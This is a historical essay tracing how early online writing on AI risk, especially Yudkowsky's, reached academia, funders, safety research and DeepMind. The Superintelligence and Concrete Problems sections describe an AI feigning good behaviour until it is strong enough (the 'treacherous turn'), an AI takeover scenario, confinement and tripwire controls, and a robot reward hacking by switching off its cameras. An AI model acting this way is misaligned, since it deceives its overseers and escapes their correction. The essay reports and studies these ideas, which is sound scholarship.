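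The book gave Yudkowsky's ideas a university publisher and two academic editors, but not much independent scrutiny. Editors usually invite the contributors to an edited volume, and one of this book's editors, Bostrom, had known Yudkowsky's work since the days of the Extropians mailing list. The chapter is therefore good evidence that Bostrom thought well of Yudkowsky, but weaker evidence that other academics did.

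### The textbook

Better evidence came from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, two computer scientists outside that circle. The third edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, came out in 2009. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), 1,200 universities used the book. The textbook cites Yudkowsky's chapter in at least two places. On page 27, Russell and Norvig name it together with Omohundro's paper on AI drives and say that making sure an AI is really friendly is "also a concern". They cite it again in chapter 26, in a section on ethics and risks.

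That section covers six risks. Russell and Norvig gave the first five, which include unemployment and the loss of accountability, a paragraph or two each. They gave three and a half pages to the sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race. They saw three ways in which it could happen:

- The machine may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't there and launches a counterattack.
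- Its designers may give it the wrong goal. A machine told to minimise human suffering might reason that people will always find some way to suffer, and kill everyone.
- It may learn its way into behaviour nobody intended. Russell and Norvig thought this the most serious of the three, and the only one unique to AI.

Under the last heading, they summarised Yudkowsky's advice to designers, which was to build in friendliness from the start, admit that their design may be flawed, and expect the machine to change. They added that fixed values would not work, because a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of its time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But values that change are risky too. A machine might learn that people think it acceptable to kill insects because insect brains are primitive, and then apply the same reasoning to people.

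LessWrong readers were delighted, and one called the textbook's coverage the biggest boost in legitimacy for Friendly AI that he could think of. But in the comments on *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, another reader doubted that Russell and Norvig had understood Yudkowsky's chapter. They had described the challenge as one of "mechanism design" and "checks and balances", which suggests several agents constraining one another, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to get a single agent's goals right. Someone else replied that a textbook for beginners has to simplify. If the objection is right, many students learnt to attribute to Yudkowsky a position he did not hold.

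The textbook passes the transmission test because it names Yudkowsky's chapter and restates some of its content. It is harder to credit him with the authors' worry itself. The same pages quote Good on the intelligence explosion and discuss Asimov, Minsky and Omohundro, so the authors had several other sources for the idea that AI might be dangerous.

### Chalmers and the singularity

David Chalmers was already one of the best-known philosophers of mind when he published *The Singularity* (2010), a long article on the intelligence explosion, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He says in the first footnote that it was prompted by an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, both from the institute, also commented on the paper.

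Chalmers wrote that academics had largely ignored the subject since Good, and that most of the discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at the institute's workshops. He named a few exceptions, including Bostrom, Hanson and FHI. He thought the speculative flavour of the idea might have put academics off, and wanted to give them an argument they could examine step by step. It has three premises:

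1. There will be AI as intelligent as people.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that there will be AI as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse.

Each premise includes the condition that nothing prevents it, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers was more cautious about dates than Yudkowsky, who had predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others, and he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

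Chalmers supported the first premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation, which holds that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The third premise depends on each generation of machines being able to improve on itself by enough. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the improvements might shrink each time and level off, a problem Good had left open. In his reply to the commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that he had ruled this out by definition, since each step in his argument had to add at least some fixed amount of intelligence. This makes the argument valid, but sceptics doubt that machines could keep taking steps of that size.

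Chalmers referred his readers to "Creating Friendly AI" for the problem of giving machines good values, calling it a far more extensive treatment than his own. The recommendation was striking from an eminent philosopher, because the document was nine years old and existed only on the web, and Yudkowsky, the self-taught writer who wrote it, already thought much of it obsolete. It also suggests that the Oxford chapter made Yudkowsky easier to cite, but that academics could have cited him without it.

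Chalmers linked the objection that a superintelligence would reject immoral goals to Immanuel Kant. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might also bring a morality explosion. Chalmers leaned towards David Hume's view that reason does not determine what anyone values, but he was not certain. He remarked that this old dispute might have enormous practical consequences.

At a party after the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, Chalmers and Uziel Awret agreed that the talk would suit a special issue. Awret's *Introduction* (2012) reports that they received enough commentaries to fill two issues. Chalmers counted 26, including nine by academic philosophers and eight by AI researchers. About fifteen were at least sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. Only three of the seven engaged with his premises in detail.

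McDermott suggested that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved more attention than a singularity, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That would still leave millions to think about the environment, he said.

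The symposium made the intelligence explosion a respectable topic for a philosophy journal, but it did less to make AI risk one. By Chalmers's count, about twelve commentaries dealt mainly with whether human-level AI or a singularity would happen, and six with consciousness or personal identity. Only three dealt mainly with how to make a singularity go well. One was Hanson's. Another, by Ben Goertzel, proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman machine that would watch over humanity and hold off anything more powerful until people were ready for it. The third, by Roman Yampolskiy, discussed how to keep a dangerous AI confined.

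### The Oxford connection

FHI made the subject more respectable by linking it to Oxford. Chalmers brought his talk to the university's Examination Schools in May 2010, and FHI organised it with the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics, according to the Oxford Martin School's notice, *Lecture* (2010). FHI also issued its own technical reports, including a 2008 study of brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom that supported Chalmers's first premise. Journal referees do not normally review technical reports, so the Oxford name probably helped philosophers take this one seriously.

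Academics and writers outside universities debated AI risk online and sometimes published together. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether one AI could rapidly leave the rest of the world behind, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces Hanson as a professor at George Mason University and a research associate of FHI, and Yudkowsky as a research fellow at MIRI. Yudkowsky reached academic readers by writing with people who had university posts. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a chapter he wrote with Bostrom for the *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, covers both the safety of advanced machines and their possible moral status.

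### The argument of *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) was the first long academic treatment of AI risk. Bostrom set out to refute what he called the null hypothesis, that for now we can reasonably ignore the prospect of machines much cleverer than people. He said in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong and that such machines seemed somewhat likely to arrive this century, but he did not argue that they were close.

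The argument begins with the routes to superintelligence, which include AI, brain emulation and the genetic enhancement of people. Bostrom thought AI the most likely, partly because it is easy to copy software, edit it and give it more memory. He then asked how fast a machine would improve, and answered with a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. If developers put in 100 units of effort a year and each point of improvement takes 10 units, the system gains 10 points a year. Suppose that at 100 points it begins to do research on itself, contributing as many units of effort each year as it has points. Total effort is then 200 units, so it gains 20 points that year. The next year it contributes 120 units and gains 22 points, then more than 24, with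 the gains continuing to grow. But if the effort needed for each point also rises, from 10 units to 11 and then 12, the system gains 20 points every year and its growth does not accelerate. Much of the dispute about a sudden takeoff is about which pattern is more realistic.

If the takeoff is fast, one project might gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let it do what it likes with the world. The outcome would then depend on the machine's goals, and Bostrom used the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses to argue that these would probably be bad for us. Testing might not reveal the problem, because a weak machine with goals we would oppose has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to pursue them openly, a shift Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

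The second half of the book is about control. Bostrom separated ways of limiting what a machine can do, such as confining it or setting tripwires that shut it down, from ways of shaping its goals. He found serious faults in nearly all of them. In the last chapters, on strategy, he recommended that society slow down dangerous technologies, speed up those that protect against them, and develop superintelligence only for the good of all humanity.

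### What the book owes to Yudkowsky

Bostrom's acknowledgements list sixty people with whom he had extensive discussions. The list is alphabetical and does not single out Yudkowsky, who appears along with his MIRI colleagues Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman. It also includes Chalmers, Dennett, Russell, the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, and the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Shulman and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, are in a smaller group that Bostrom thanked for especially detailed comments.

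His influence is easier to see in the text. At least four passages draw on his work directly.

| Page | What Bostrom took up | Yudkowsky's source |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | A scale of intelligence on which the village idiot stands very close to Einstein | The 2008 chapter |
| 98 | A takeover in which an AI orders DNA by post and has someone mix it into tiny machines | The 2008 chapter |
| 197 | An AI that treats its present values as a guess at the right ones | "Creating Friendly AI", 2001 |
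| 211–216 | Coherent Extrapolated Volition | The 2004 proposal |

These passages fill perhaps ten of the 260 pages, but their importance is out of proportion to their length. Coherent Extrapolated Volition is the first detailed answer Bostrom considers to the question of which values a superintelligence should have, and he gives it more space than the alternatives in the same chapter. The comparison with Einstein supports his case for a fast takeoff, because a machine that took years to reach the level of the village idiot might pass Einstein soon afterwards.

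Most of the book's structure is Bostrom's own. He defined the terms, classified the methods of control, and compared machines that only answer questions with machines that carry out orders or act on their own. He also worked through possibilities that get less attention in the early community writing, such as a world of many competing AIs in which wages fall below what people need to live. Burden and colleagues describe the book as collating ideas that were already in circulation. That is fair to many of its parts but understates the work of fitting them together.

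### How scholars received it

Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), published in the journal *Futures*. He judged it by far the best work on the subject and thought it had demolished the null hypothesis. Before it, he wrote, readers had mostly had to make do with conference papers, edited volumes of mixed content and books by journalists. He was less impressed by the chapters on strategy. He found it hard to disagree that society should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but thought Bostrom said little about which ones or how. He also noted that scholars had long called for building social values into technology.

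Brundage set out three objections to the idea of a sudden takeoff. Hanson argued that "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it, and no one project is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Bostrom's chapter on competing AIs covers the world Hanson expected, so the objection weakens the takeover story more than the book. Brundage thought Bostrom's advice on designing safe machines would be useful even if no single machine ever dominated.

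Katja Grace, an otherwise sympathetic researcher, questioned Bostrom's ratio. If effort drives progress, technologies that attract more funding should generally improve faster, and she found surprisingly little evidence that they do. This leaves a central step in his argument less well supported than the formula makes it seem, though it does not refute him, because money is a crude measure of effort.

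Yoshua Bengio, who did not yet share the concern, suggested that intelligence might reach a limit. Some problems get exponentially harder as they get bigger, and a larger brain may not help much. Whales and elephants, for example, have bigger brains than ours but are not superintelligent. Yudkowsky later answered this kind of argument in his interview with Horgan. He said that chess programs kept improving after they reached the human level, and that nerve fibres carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light, so there is no reason to think the brain is near any physical limit. He was more convincing about hardware than about the difficulty of the problems, which more speed may not overcome.

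Brundage took Hanson's objection from a post on Overcoming Bias and Grace's from LessWrong, where she was leading readers through the book a section at a time. By 2015, an author in an academic journal could cite the rationalists' blogs for criticism of an Oxford professor's book. Philosophers had not yet produced much criticism of their own, and some of the book's best-informed readers were still writing online.

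### Translator or source

On one reading of this history, the community worked out the ideas on mailing lists and blogs, and Bostrom put them into a form that academics would accept. The passages on Coherent Extrapolated Volition fit this reading well, and so does Chalmers's remark that most of the discussion had taken place outside universities.

On the other reading, Bostrom was an academic source from the start, and the community spread his work. He had published a paper on the arrival of superintelligence in 1998. By 2003, five years before Yudkowsky's chapter came out, he was defending the subject against five critics in *Futures*, which later published Brundage's review. *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* restated his claims that machines had a substantial chance of outsmarting people within 50 years and that scholars should therefore pay serious attention. Given these papers,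 it is a little odd that Yudkowsky wrote in his draft that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works to cite on AI as a global catastrophic risk. Perhaps he did not count short papers as major works.

The first reading is right about where several important parts of the book came from, and the second is right about Bostrom's standing and his early publications. Neither adequately describes how the two men exchanged ideas. Bostrom edited Yudkowsky's chapter, Yudkowsky thanked him for comments on it, they wrote another chapter together, and Bostrom then used the first one in his book. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that ideas had leaked out of the project into a wider conversation while others came in, and that the influences were "too many to fully document". Counting his footnotes therefore cannot separate them.

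Citations don't record what people learnt in conversation, and they can also make an influence look larger than it was. Yudkowsky cited Hibbard in order to disagree with him. Chalmers's bibliography is more misleading. It lists four texts by Yudkowsky, but Chalmers recalls that he began thinking about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in the early 1990s. He believed then that he had invented the idea, though he suspects he had picked it up from Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). He defended it on Australian television in 1996 and didn't find Yudkowsky's website until 1997. There he first met the word "singularity" and the idea that machines might get faster and cleverer at the same time. He then published no paper on the subject for more than a decade, until Yudkowsky's institute invited him to give a talk.

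## Readers who became safety researchers

Chalmers published a long article on the intelligence explosion without changing careers, but a research field also needs people who will work on its problems for years. Admirers of the early writers say the essays recruited many such people. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's most prominent safety researchers say Yudkowsky's writing shaped their decision to join the field. They mention his warnings about AI and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his fan fiction in which Harry studies magic as a scientist would.

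The transmission test calls for this kind of testimony, but it leaves out everyone who came to AI safety by another route. The Harry Potter story also complicates the claim, because it led readers to the arguments about AI on LessWrong but isn't one itself.

### Open Philanthropy's survey

The most detailed figures come from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Eli Rose designed the survey with Claire Zabel, who led the funder's grants in this area. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the funder wanted to know what had brought promising people into the work it cared about, so it could decide which projects to support.

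Open Philanthropy chose the respondents by asking well-connected advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people who did, or might do, work that mattered for the long-term future. The advisers had to consider these people's careers especially valuable and to have formed that view since mid-2017. Invitees also had to know effective altruism well enough not to find the questions odd. As a rough guide, advisers were to recommend someone only if they would rather lose a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation than see that person barred from the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 replied. Each received $200, and Rose guessed that a typical respondent spent three hours on the questions.

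Many of the respondents worked on AI risk or planned to, but others worked on biosecurity or on expanding the effective altruism movement, and a good number had not decided.

Open Philanthropy measured influence in four ways:

- Respondents named the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do.
- Rose counted how many people mentioned each influence anywhere in that part of the survey.
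- Respondents rated a list of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with equal deductions for harm.
- They picked the three items on that list that had helped them most.

Rose did each calculation twice. The second time, he gave more weight to people whose careers a small group of advisers thought were more valuable. He stressed that these weights were guesses.

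| Source of influence | Share among the 34 listed items | Share once direct contact with individuals counts |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Specific people | not included | about 30% |
| Books, blog posts and other content | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Local groups and discussion sites | 10–20% | about 10% |

The last column rests only on the first of the four measures, the open question about the four most important things.

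Seven influences did well on most measures: the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, FHI, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong was in a second tier with OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. All three scored well on some measures and much worse on others. Respondents rated LessWrong separately from Yudkowsky's writing, which many of them would have read there, so the site's lower rank does not mean the community's writing mattered less.

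Works by each of three authors influenced these people at least as much as some whole organisations did. But the 15% for written content covers everything from Singer on poverty to books on choosing a career. It is also 15% of only those answers that named a particular person, organisation, text or meeting place, which made up 38% of the 867 answers to the open question. The rest included things like medical school, a generally altruistic outlook and family support. Written content of every kind therefore accounts for only about 6% of all the answers.

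This figure may be too low, because people tend to credit the last step they remember. If someone at 80,000 Hours talks a student into AI safety, the student will name that person rather than the essays that persuaded the person years before. FHI's score has a similar problem, since Bostrom founded the institute and wrote many of his works there.

The answers also depended on how Rose asked. Open Philanthropy came first or second when its name was on the list, and thirteenth or fifteenth when respondents had to think of it themselves. Respondents knew that the funder could see who had said what. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves, leaving an item out of their top four and later ranking it above one they had included.

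### First contact

Rose also read each person's account of how they first encountered the ideas of effective altruism or related ones, such as rationality and existential risk. Open Philanthropy reports that the most common route was a friend, partner or relative. Another person played at least a small part in 79 of the 217 cases, or 36%. No single person introduced more than two respondents, so the introductions came mostly through ordinary friendships rather than from a few active recruiters.

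In borderline cases Rose favoured the writing. If a friend mentioned the Harry Potter story in passing, and the respondent read all of it and moved on to LessWrong, Rose recorded the story as the first contact. He suspected he did this because any friend could have recommended it, but no other story would have had the same effect. He admitted that he might have applied this counterfactual reasoning inconsistently.

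A somewhat larger share of these respondents came through LessWrong or the Harry Potter story than in the 2020 EA Survey, an open questionnaire that about ten times as many people answered. Others began with *Wait But Why*, a popular blog whose post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil. These readers met the early ideas second-hand, in a more enjoyable form.

The median respondent first heard of any of these ideas in 2015, at the age of 20. By then *Superintelligence* had been published and deep learning was advancing quickly, so the news was already making the old arguments more plausible when many respondents first heard them.

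### What the survey misses

Rose calls the results primarily "data about success stories". Someone who read LessWrong in 2010, thought it absurd and chose another career is not in the sample. The survey can therefore show that some readers became researchers, but not how often reading had that effect. The questionnaire included a question about whether something else would have had the same effect, but none of the four measures uses the answers.

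The selection of respondents may bias the results in either direction. Anyone who came to AI safety through an ordinary computer science degree and had little to do with effective altruism was unlikely to be invited, which makes the movement's books and organisations look more important to the field than they were. Some of the advisers who recommended respondents also worked for organisations on the list.

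But the survey misses much of the early writing's likely effect. Rose wanted people who had recently come to the funder's attention, and he thought most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018. The criteria mostly excluded people who read Yudkowsky's posts in 2008 and were well known in the field by 2016. These are the people the early writing is most likely to have recruited, so the survey is better evidence about later entrants than about the founders.

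Later surveys have mostly dealt with other questions. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, mainly about who they were and what they believed. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* covers a questionnaire for people who had taken an introductory course, most of whom planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. Nonlinear's *How to become an AI safety researcher* uses interviews to trace individual paths into the field, but warns that its sample is not random and omits people who failed to get in. For the founders, it is more useful to look at who wrote the papers that started the technical work.

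### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Mind the Gap!* credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical concerns into a technical research programme. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote the paper for machine learning researchers, many of whom disliked the subject. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, watched four White House symposia on AI that summer. In *Transcript* (2016), Conn recalled that speakers often insisted the talks should cover only short-term issues.

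Amodei and colleagues avoided that quarrel by writing about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

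The paper's examples use an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The table's third column gives the closest match in the older writing, though Amodei and colleagues did not always get the problem from that source.

| Problem | How the cleaning robot goes wrong | Closest earlier idea |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean | Short rules leave out things that people value (Yudkowsky) |
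| Reward hacking | It switches off its cameras so that it sees no mess | "Wireheading", in which a machine seizes control of its own reward |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away someone's phone because it can't keep asking what belongs to whom | Machines act faster than people can check (Wiener) |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | No close match |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | A network that learnt to recognise the weather instead of tanks (Yudkowsky) |

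The tank story comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and is probably apocryphal. Army researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It does well in tests but fails in use, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the network has learnt to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky used the story to argue that an AI might seem friendly in the laboratory but prove unfriendly once its circumstances changed.

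Amodei and colleagues also reported that machine learning already had a sizeable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, but much less on side effects and reward hacking, which are two of the problems closest to the early writing. This suggests that the early writers had noticed something that machine learning researchers had largely neglected. But Amodei and colleagues suggested that these problems had been neglected because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can do much damage in these ways. If so, researchers would soon have run into both problems anyway as they built better agents.

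The paper's discussion of side effects shows how a familiar worry became something researchers could experiment on. The obvious remedy is to penalise the robot in proportion to how much the room has changed since the start, but the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. A better rule compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, though "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that stops while carrying a heavy box. Another idea is to penalise the robot for having influence, as measured by information theory. But a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses would count as only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not. The robot might also smash a vase now to get rid of its power to smash it later.

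None of this requires believing in an intelligence explosion. In the OpenAI post *Concrete AI safety problems*, Christiano and Brockman said that many of the problems were not new and that the paper contributed by exploring them in cutting-edge systems.

### Learning what people want

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed goals that are hard to write down. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can, and a programmer normally supplies the formula for the reward. Such a formula is hard to write for scrambling an egg or doing a backflip, even though people can recognise a good backflip when they see one.

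Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward predictor, learnt from the answers how much reward to assign to any piece of behaviour. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that it assigns to clips A and B, it estimates the chance that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred) = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

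The chance is 50% if the two totals are equal and about 88% if they are 3 and 1. When people's choices differ from these estimates, training adjusts the predictor to fit those choices better. Meanwhile, the program practises earning as much predicted reward as possible and produces new clips for people to compare.

The method needed surprisingly little human feedback. Contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison and between half an hour and five hours on each task, and they judged less than 1% of what the program did. The program learnt to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. OpenAI later used a method developed from this one to train ChatGPT.

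The introduction to Christiano and colleagues' paper on learning from preferences cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, along with Russell and the *Concrete Problems* paper, for the worry that a machine's objectives might not match our values. This citation connects the early discussion to an important piece of engineering, but only through Bostrom's book, and the paper does not attribute the method to him. Christiano and colleagues say they follow the basic approach of Akrour and others, who published on learning from preferences in 2012 and 2014. The formula they use is a standard one from 1952, closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. By their own account, their main contribution was to make the approach work with deep learning on much harder tasks.

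Christiano and colleagues agreed with Yudkowsky that human wishes are too complicated to write down, but they responded by having a neural network define good behaviour. The early Yudkowsky would have distrusted this approach because he wanted designs that their builders understood.

### Who wrote the two papers

The two papers had ten authors in total, and Christiano and Amodei worked on both. Christiano has the clearest link to the early writers. As a student in 2010, he posted on LessWrong about using cryptography to confine an unfriendly AI, and in 2013 he was the lead author of a paper on mathematical logic with Yudkowsky and two others. Jacob Steinhardt also wrote for LessWrong as a young researcher, including a defense of a school of statistics that was unpopular on the site. Jan Leike was a research associate at FHI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told a LessWrong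 interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

Amodei's documented tie is to effective altruism. By 2017 he and Christiano were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. This puts him in the same social circle, but doesn't establish that an essay drew him in. Less is known about how Chris Olah, John Schulman, Dan Mané, Tom Brown and Miljan Martic came to the subject. They may have read the early writing, heard about it from their co-authors, or found the technical problems interesting.

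About half of the ten therefore had a visible connection to the rationalists, FHI or effective altruism. This is a much higher proportion than one would expect among machine learning researchers of the time, when the community was tiny, and it's strong evidence that the network mattered to the start of the technical field. The evidence that reading mattered is weaker, except for Christiano, who was discussing AI risk on LessWrong six years before *Concrete Problems*, though he might have found the subject without the site.

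Other papers of the time came from the same network. When the Future of Life Institute (2016) welcomed *Concrete Problems*, it noted that DeepMind and Bostrom's institute, FHI, had just published joint work on the off-switch problem, or how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

### An ethnography of the field

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and three colleagues, all then connected with Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, began studying the community from outside in 2022 and published the results in 2024 as *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", a group whose members share values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Shazeda Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that they first looked at who was doing AI safety work by examining the FTX Future Fund,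 Bankman-Fried's short-lived grant-maker. In a companion study, they asked people who worked on alignment what the work consisted of.

CITP, as the Princeton centre is known, lists four activities through which, on this account, the community sustains itself:

1. Career advice and web forums bring in new members and put them in touch with one another.
2. Forecasts of AI progress give members a shared sense of how much time is left.
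3. Safety research circulates on the forums, often without peer review, and others build on it within days or weeks.
4. Prize competitions offer money for work on questions that the community thinks important.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student realises only later that the same community is shaping what companies, universities and governments think about AI. Reading is part of this route into the field, but the student also gains friends, career advice and a job.

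In the interview, Ahmed said many recruits had studied computer science, mathematics, statistics or physics. They started with blogs and went on to *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's books and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. All the books she named were by Oxford philosophers. If her description is typical, newcomers in 2022 began with blogs but met the early writers' ideas largely through academics.

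*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* mainly warns of an epistemic monoculture, in which people who read the same books, take money from the same funders and judge one another by reputation may all make the same mistake. It offers a little evidence that outsiders seldom check the work. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, assessed by one person, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. That sample is too small to settle the matter. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes researchers who live, work and socialise in the same few neighbourhoods. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. He called the enthusiasm for studying what goes on inside neural networks "misguided" and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. His criticism supports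 the worry about money and fashion, though it also shows a prominent member of the field disagreeing in public.

One objection to the study is that it started from the grants of a fund run by effective altruists. The fund was likely to support people with ties to effective altruism, so the study would tend to find a close-knit movement. Ahmed is also an open critic of the field. She told Overthink that the release of ChatGPT was a marketing stunt and that institutions had fallen for hype. The notes to a later podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe a community sustained by its own sense of urgency. Her opinions do not make the observations false, since anyone can visit the forums and see the prizes, but they may have affected which features seemed sinister. Small scientific fields are often close-knit. Transformer notes that academics marry one another so often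 that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty couples have in finding posts at the same university.

Other scholars object to treating this community as the whole of AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) argues that the field extends well beyond existential risk. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that restricting the term to future catastrophes would make researchers less effective at preventing harm and let companies talk about safety while resisting regulation. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) rejects sorting people into a "safety" camp and an "ethics" camp that studies present-day harms. Ahmed and colleagues can fairly reply that they set other communities aside on purpose. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, the field has since responded to such criticism by taking in more work on governance and on the safety of whole systems. Counting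 more of this work as AI safety lowers the share of its researchers whom the early writers could have recruited.

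## Donors and AI companies

Until about 2015, very few people would pay researchers to work on AI risk. Some of those who did also put money into companies that now build advanced AI. There were so few that we can ask how each one came to the subject. The best evidence is a person's own statement about what changed their mind. A journalist's account based on interviews is usually second best, and inference from who knew whom is the weakest.

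### How DeepMind found its first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do almost any mental task a person can. Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis led it until August 2026, when he announced that he was handing over day-to-day control, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

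Legg was the founder with the closest link to Yudkowsky. In 2000 he was a software engineer at a New York start-up where Yudkowsky came to give a talk. Ben Goertzel, who ran the start-up, also wrote on the Extropians mailing list. Legg says he began taking superintelligence seriously with that talk, according to Keach Hagey's May 2025 *Wired* article on DeepMind's origins. This is Legg's own account, though it comes through a journalist and concerns an event 25 years earlier.

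Legg credits Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for his best-known forecast. In 2011 he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He told TIME that he had arrived at the 2028 date about a decade earlier, after reading the book. In a podcast interview, Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he said Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. People would then have more and more reason to look for algorithms that could exploit them, and by the 2020s a machine could learn from more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

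Neither piece mentions Yudkowsky, but the two stories are compatible. The talk could have persuaded Legg that superintelligence was worth thinking about, and the book could have persuaded him that it was coming soon. The talk may not have been much of a warning, because in 2000 Yudkowsky was only just giving up his wish to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. Some of his listeners may have left more eager for superintelligence than afraid of it.

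Legg stayed close to Yudkowsky's circle and accepted the problem it described, but he rejected its proposed solution. His doctoral thesis won a $10,000 prize in the Singularity Institute's name. On Halloween 2009 he spoke to 50 people at a London meeting of transhumanists, who hope to enhance human abilities through technology. His last slide, about the early 2020s, alarmed at least one listener, as Wood (2009) recorded two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. But Legg thought the institute was taking too great a risk by insisting on a single, provably safe design. He would rather have backed several teams, as a venture capitalist does, and made the leading design as safe as possible once it began to work. In his 2011 interview on LessWrong he said that any abstract analysis of safety would be shaky while nobody knew how an AGI would work.

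In 2010 DeepMind's founders needed money. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, was already the most important donor to Yudkowsky's institute. The fullest account is in Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about Hassabis and DeepMind. According to the blog Millicosm's retelling in *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, *New York Times*, 2023) also reports that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Hassabis, who had once ranked second in the world at chess among under-14s, knew that Thiel loved the game and used it to start the conversation. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investor.

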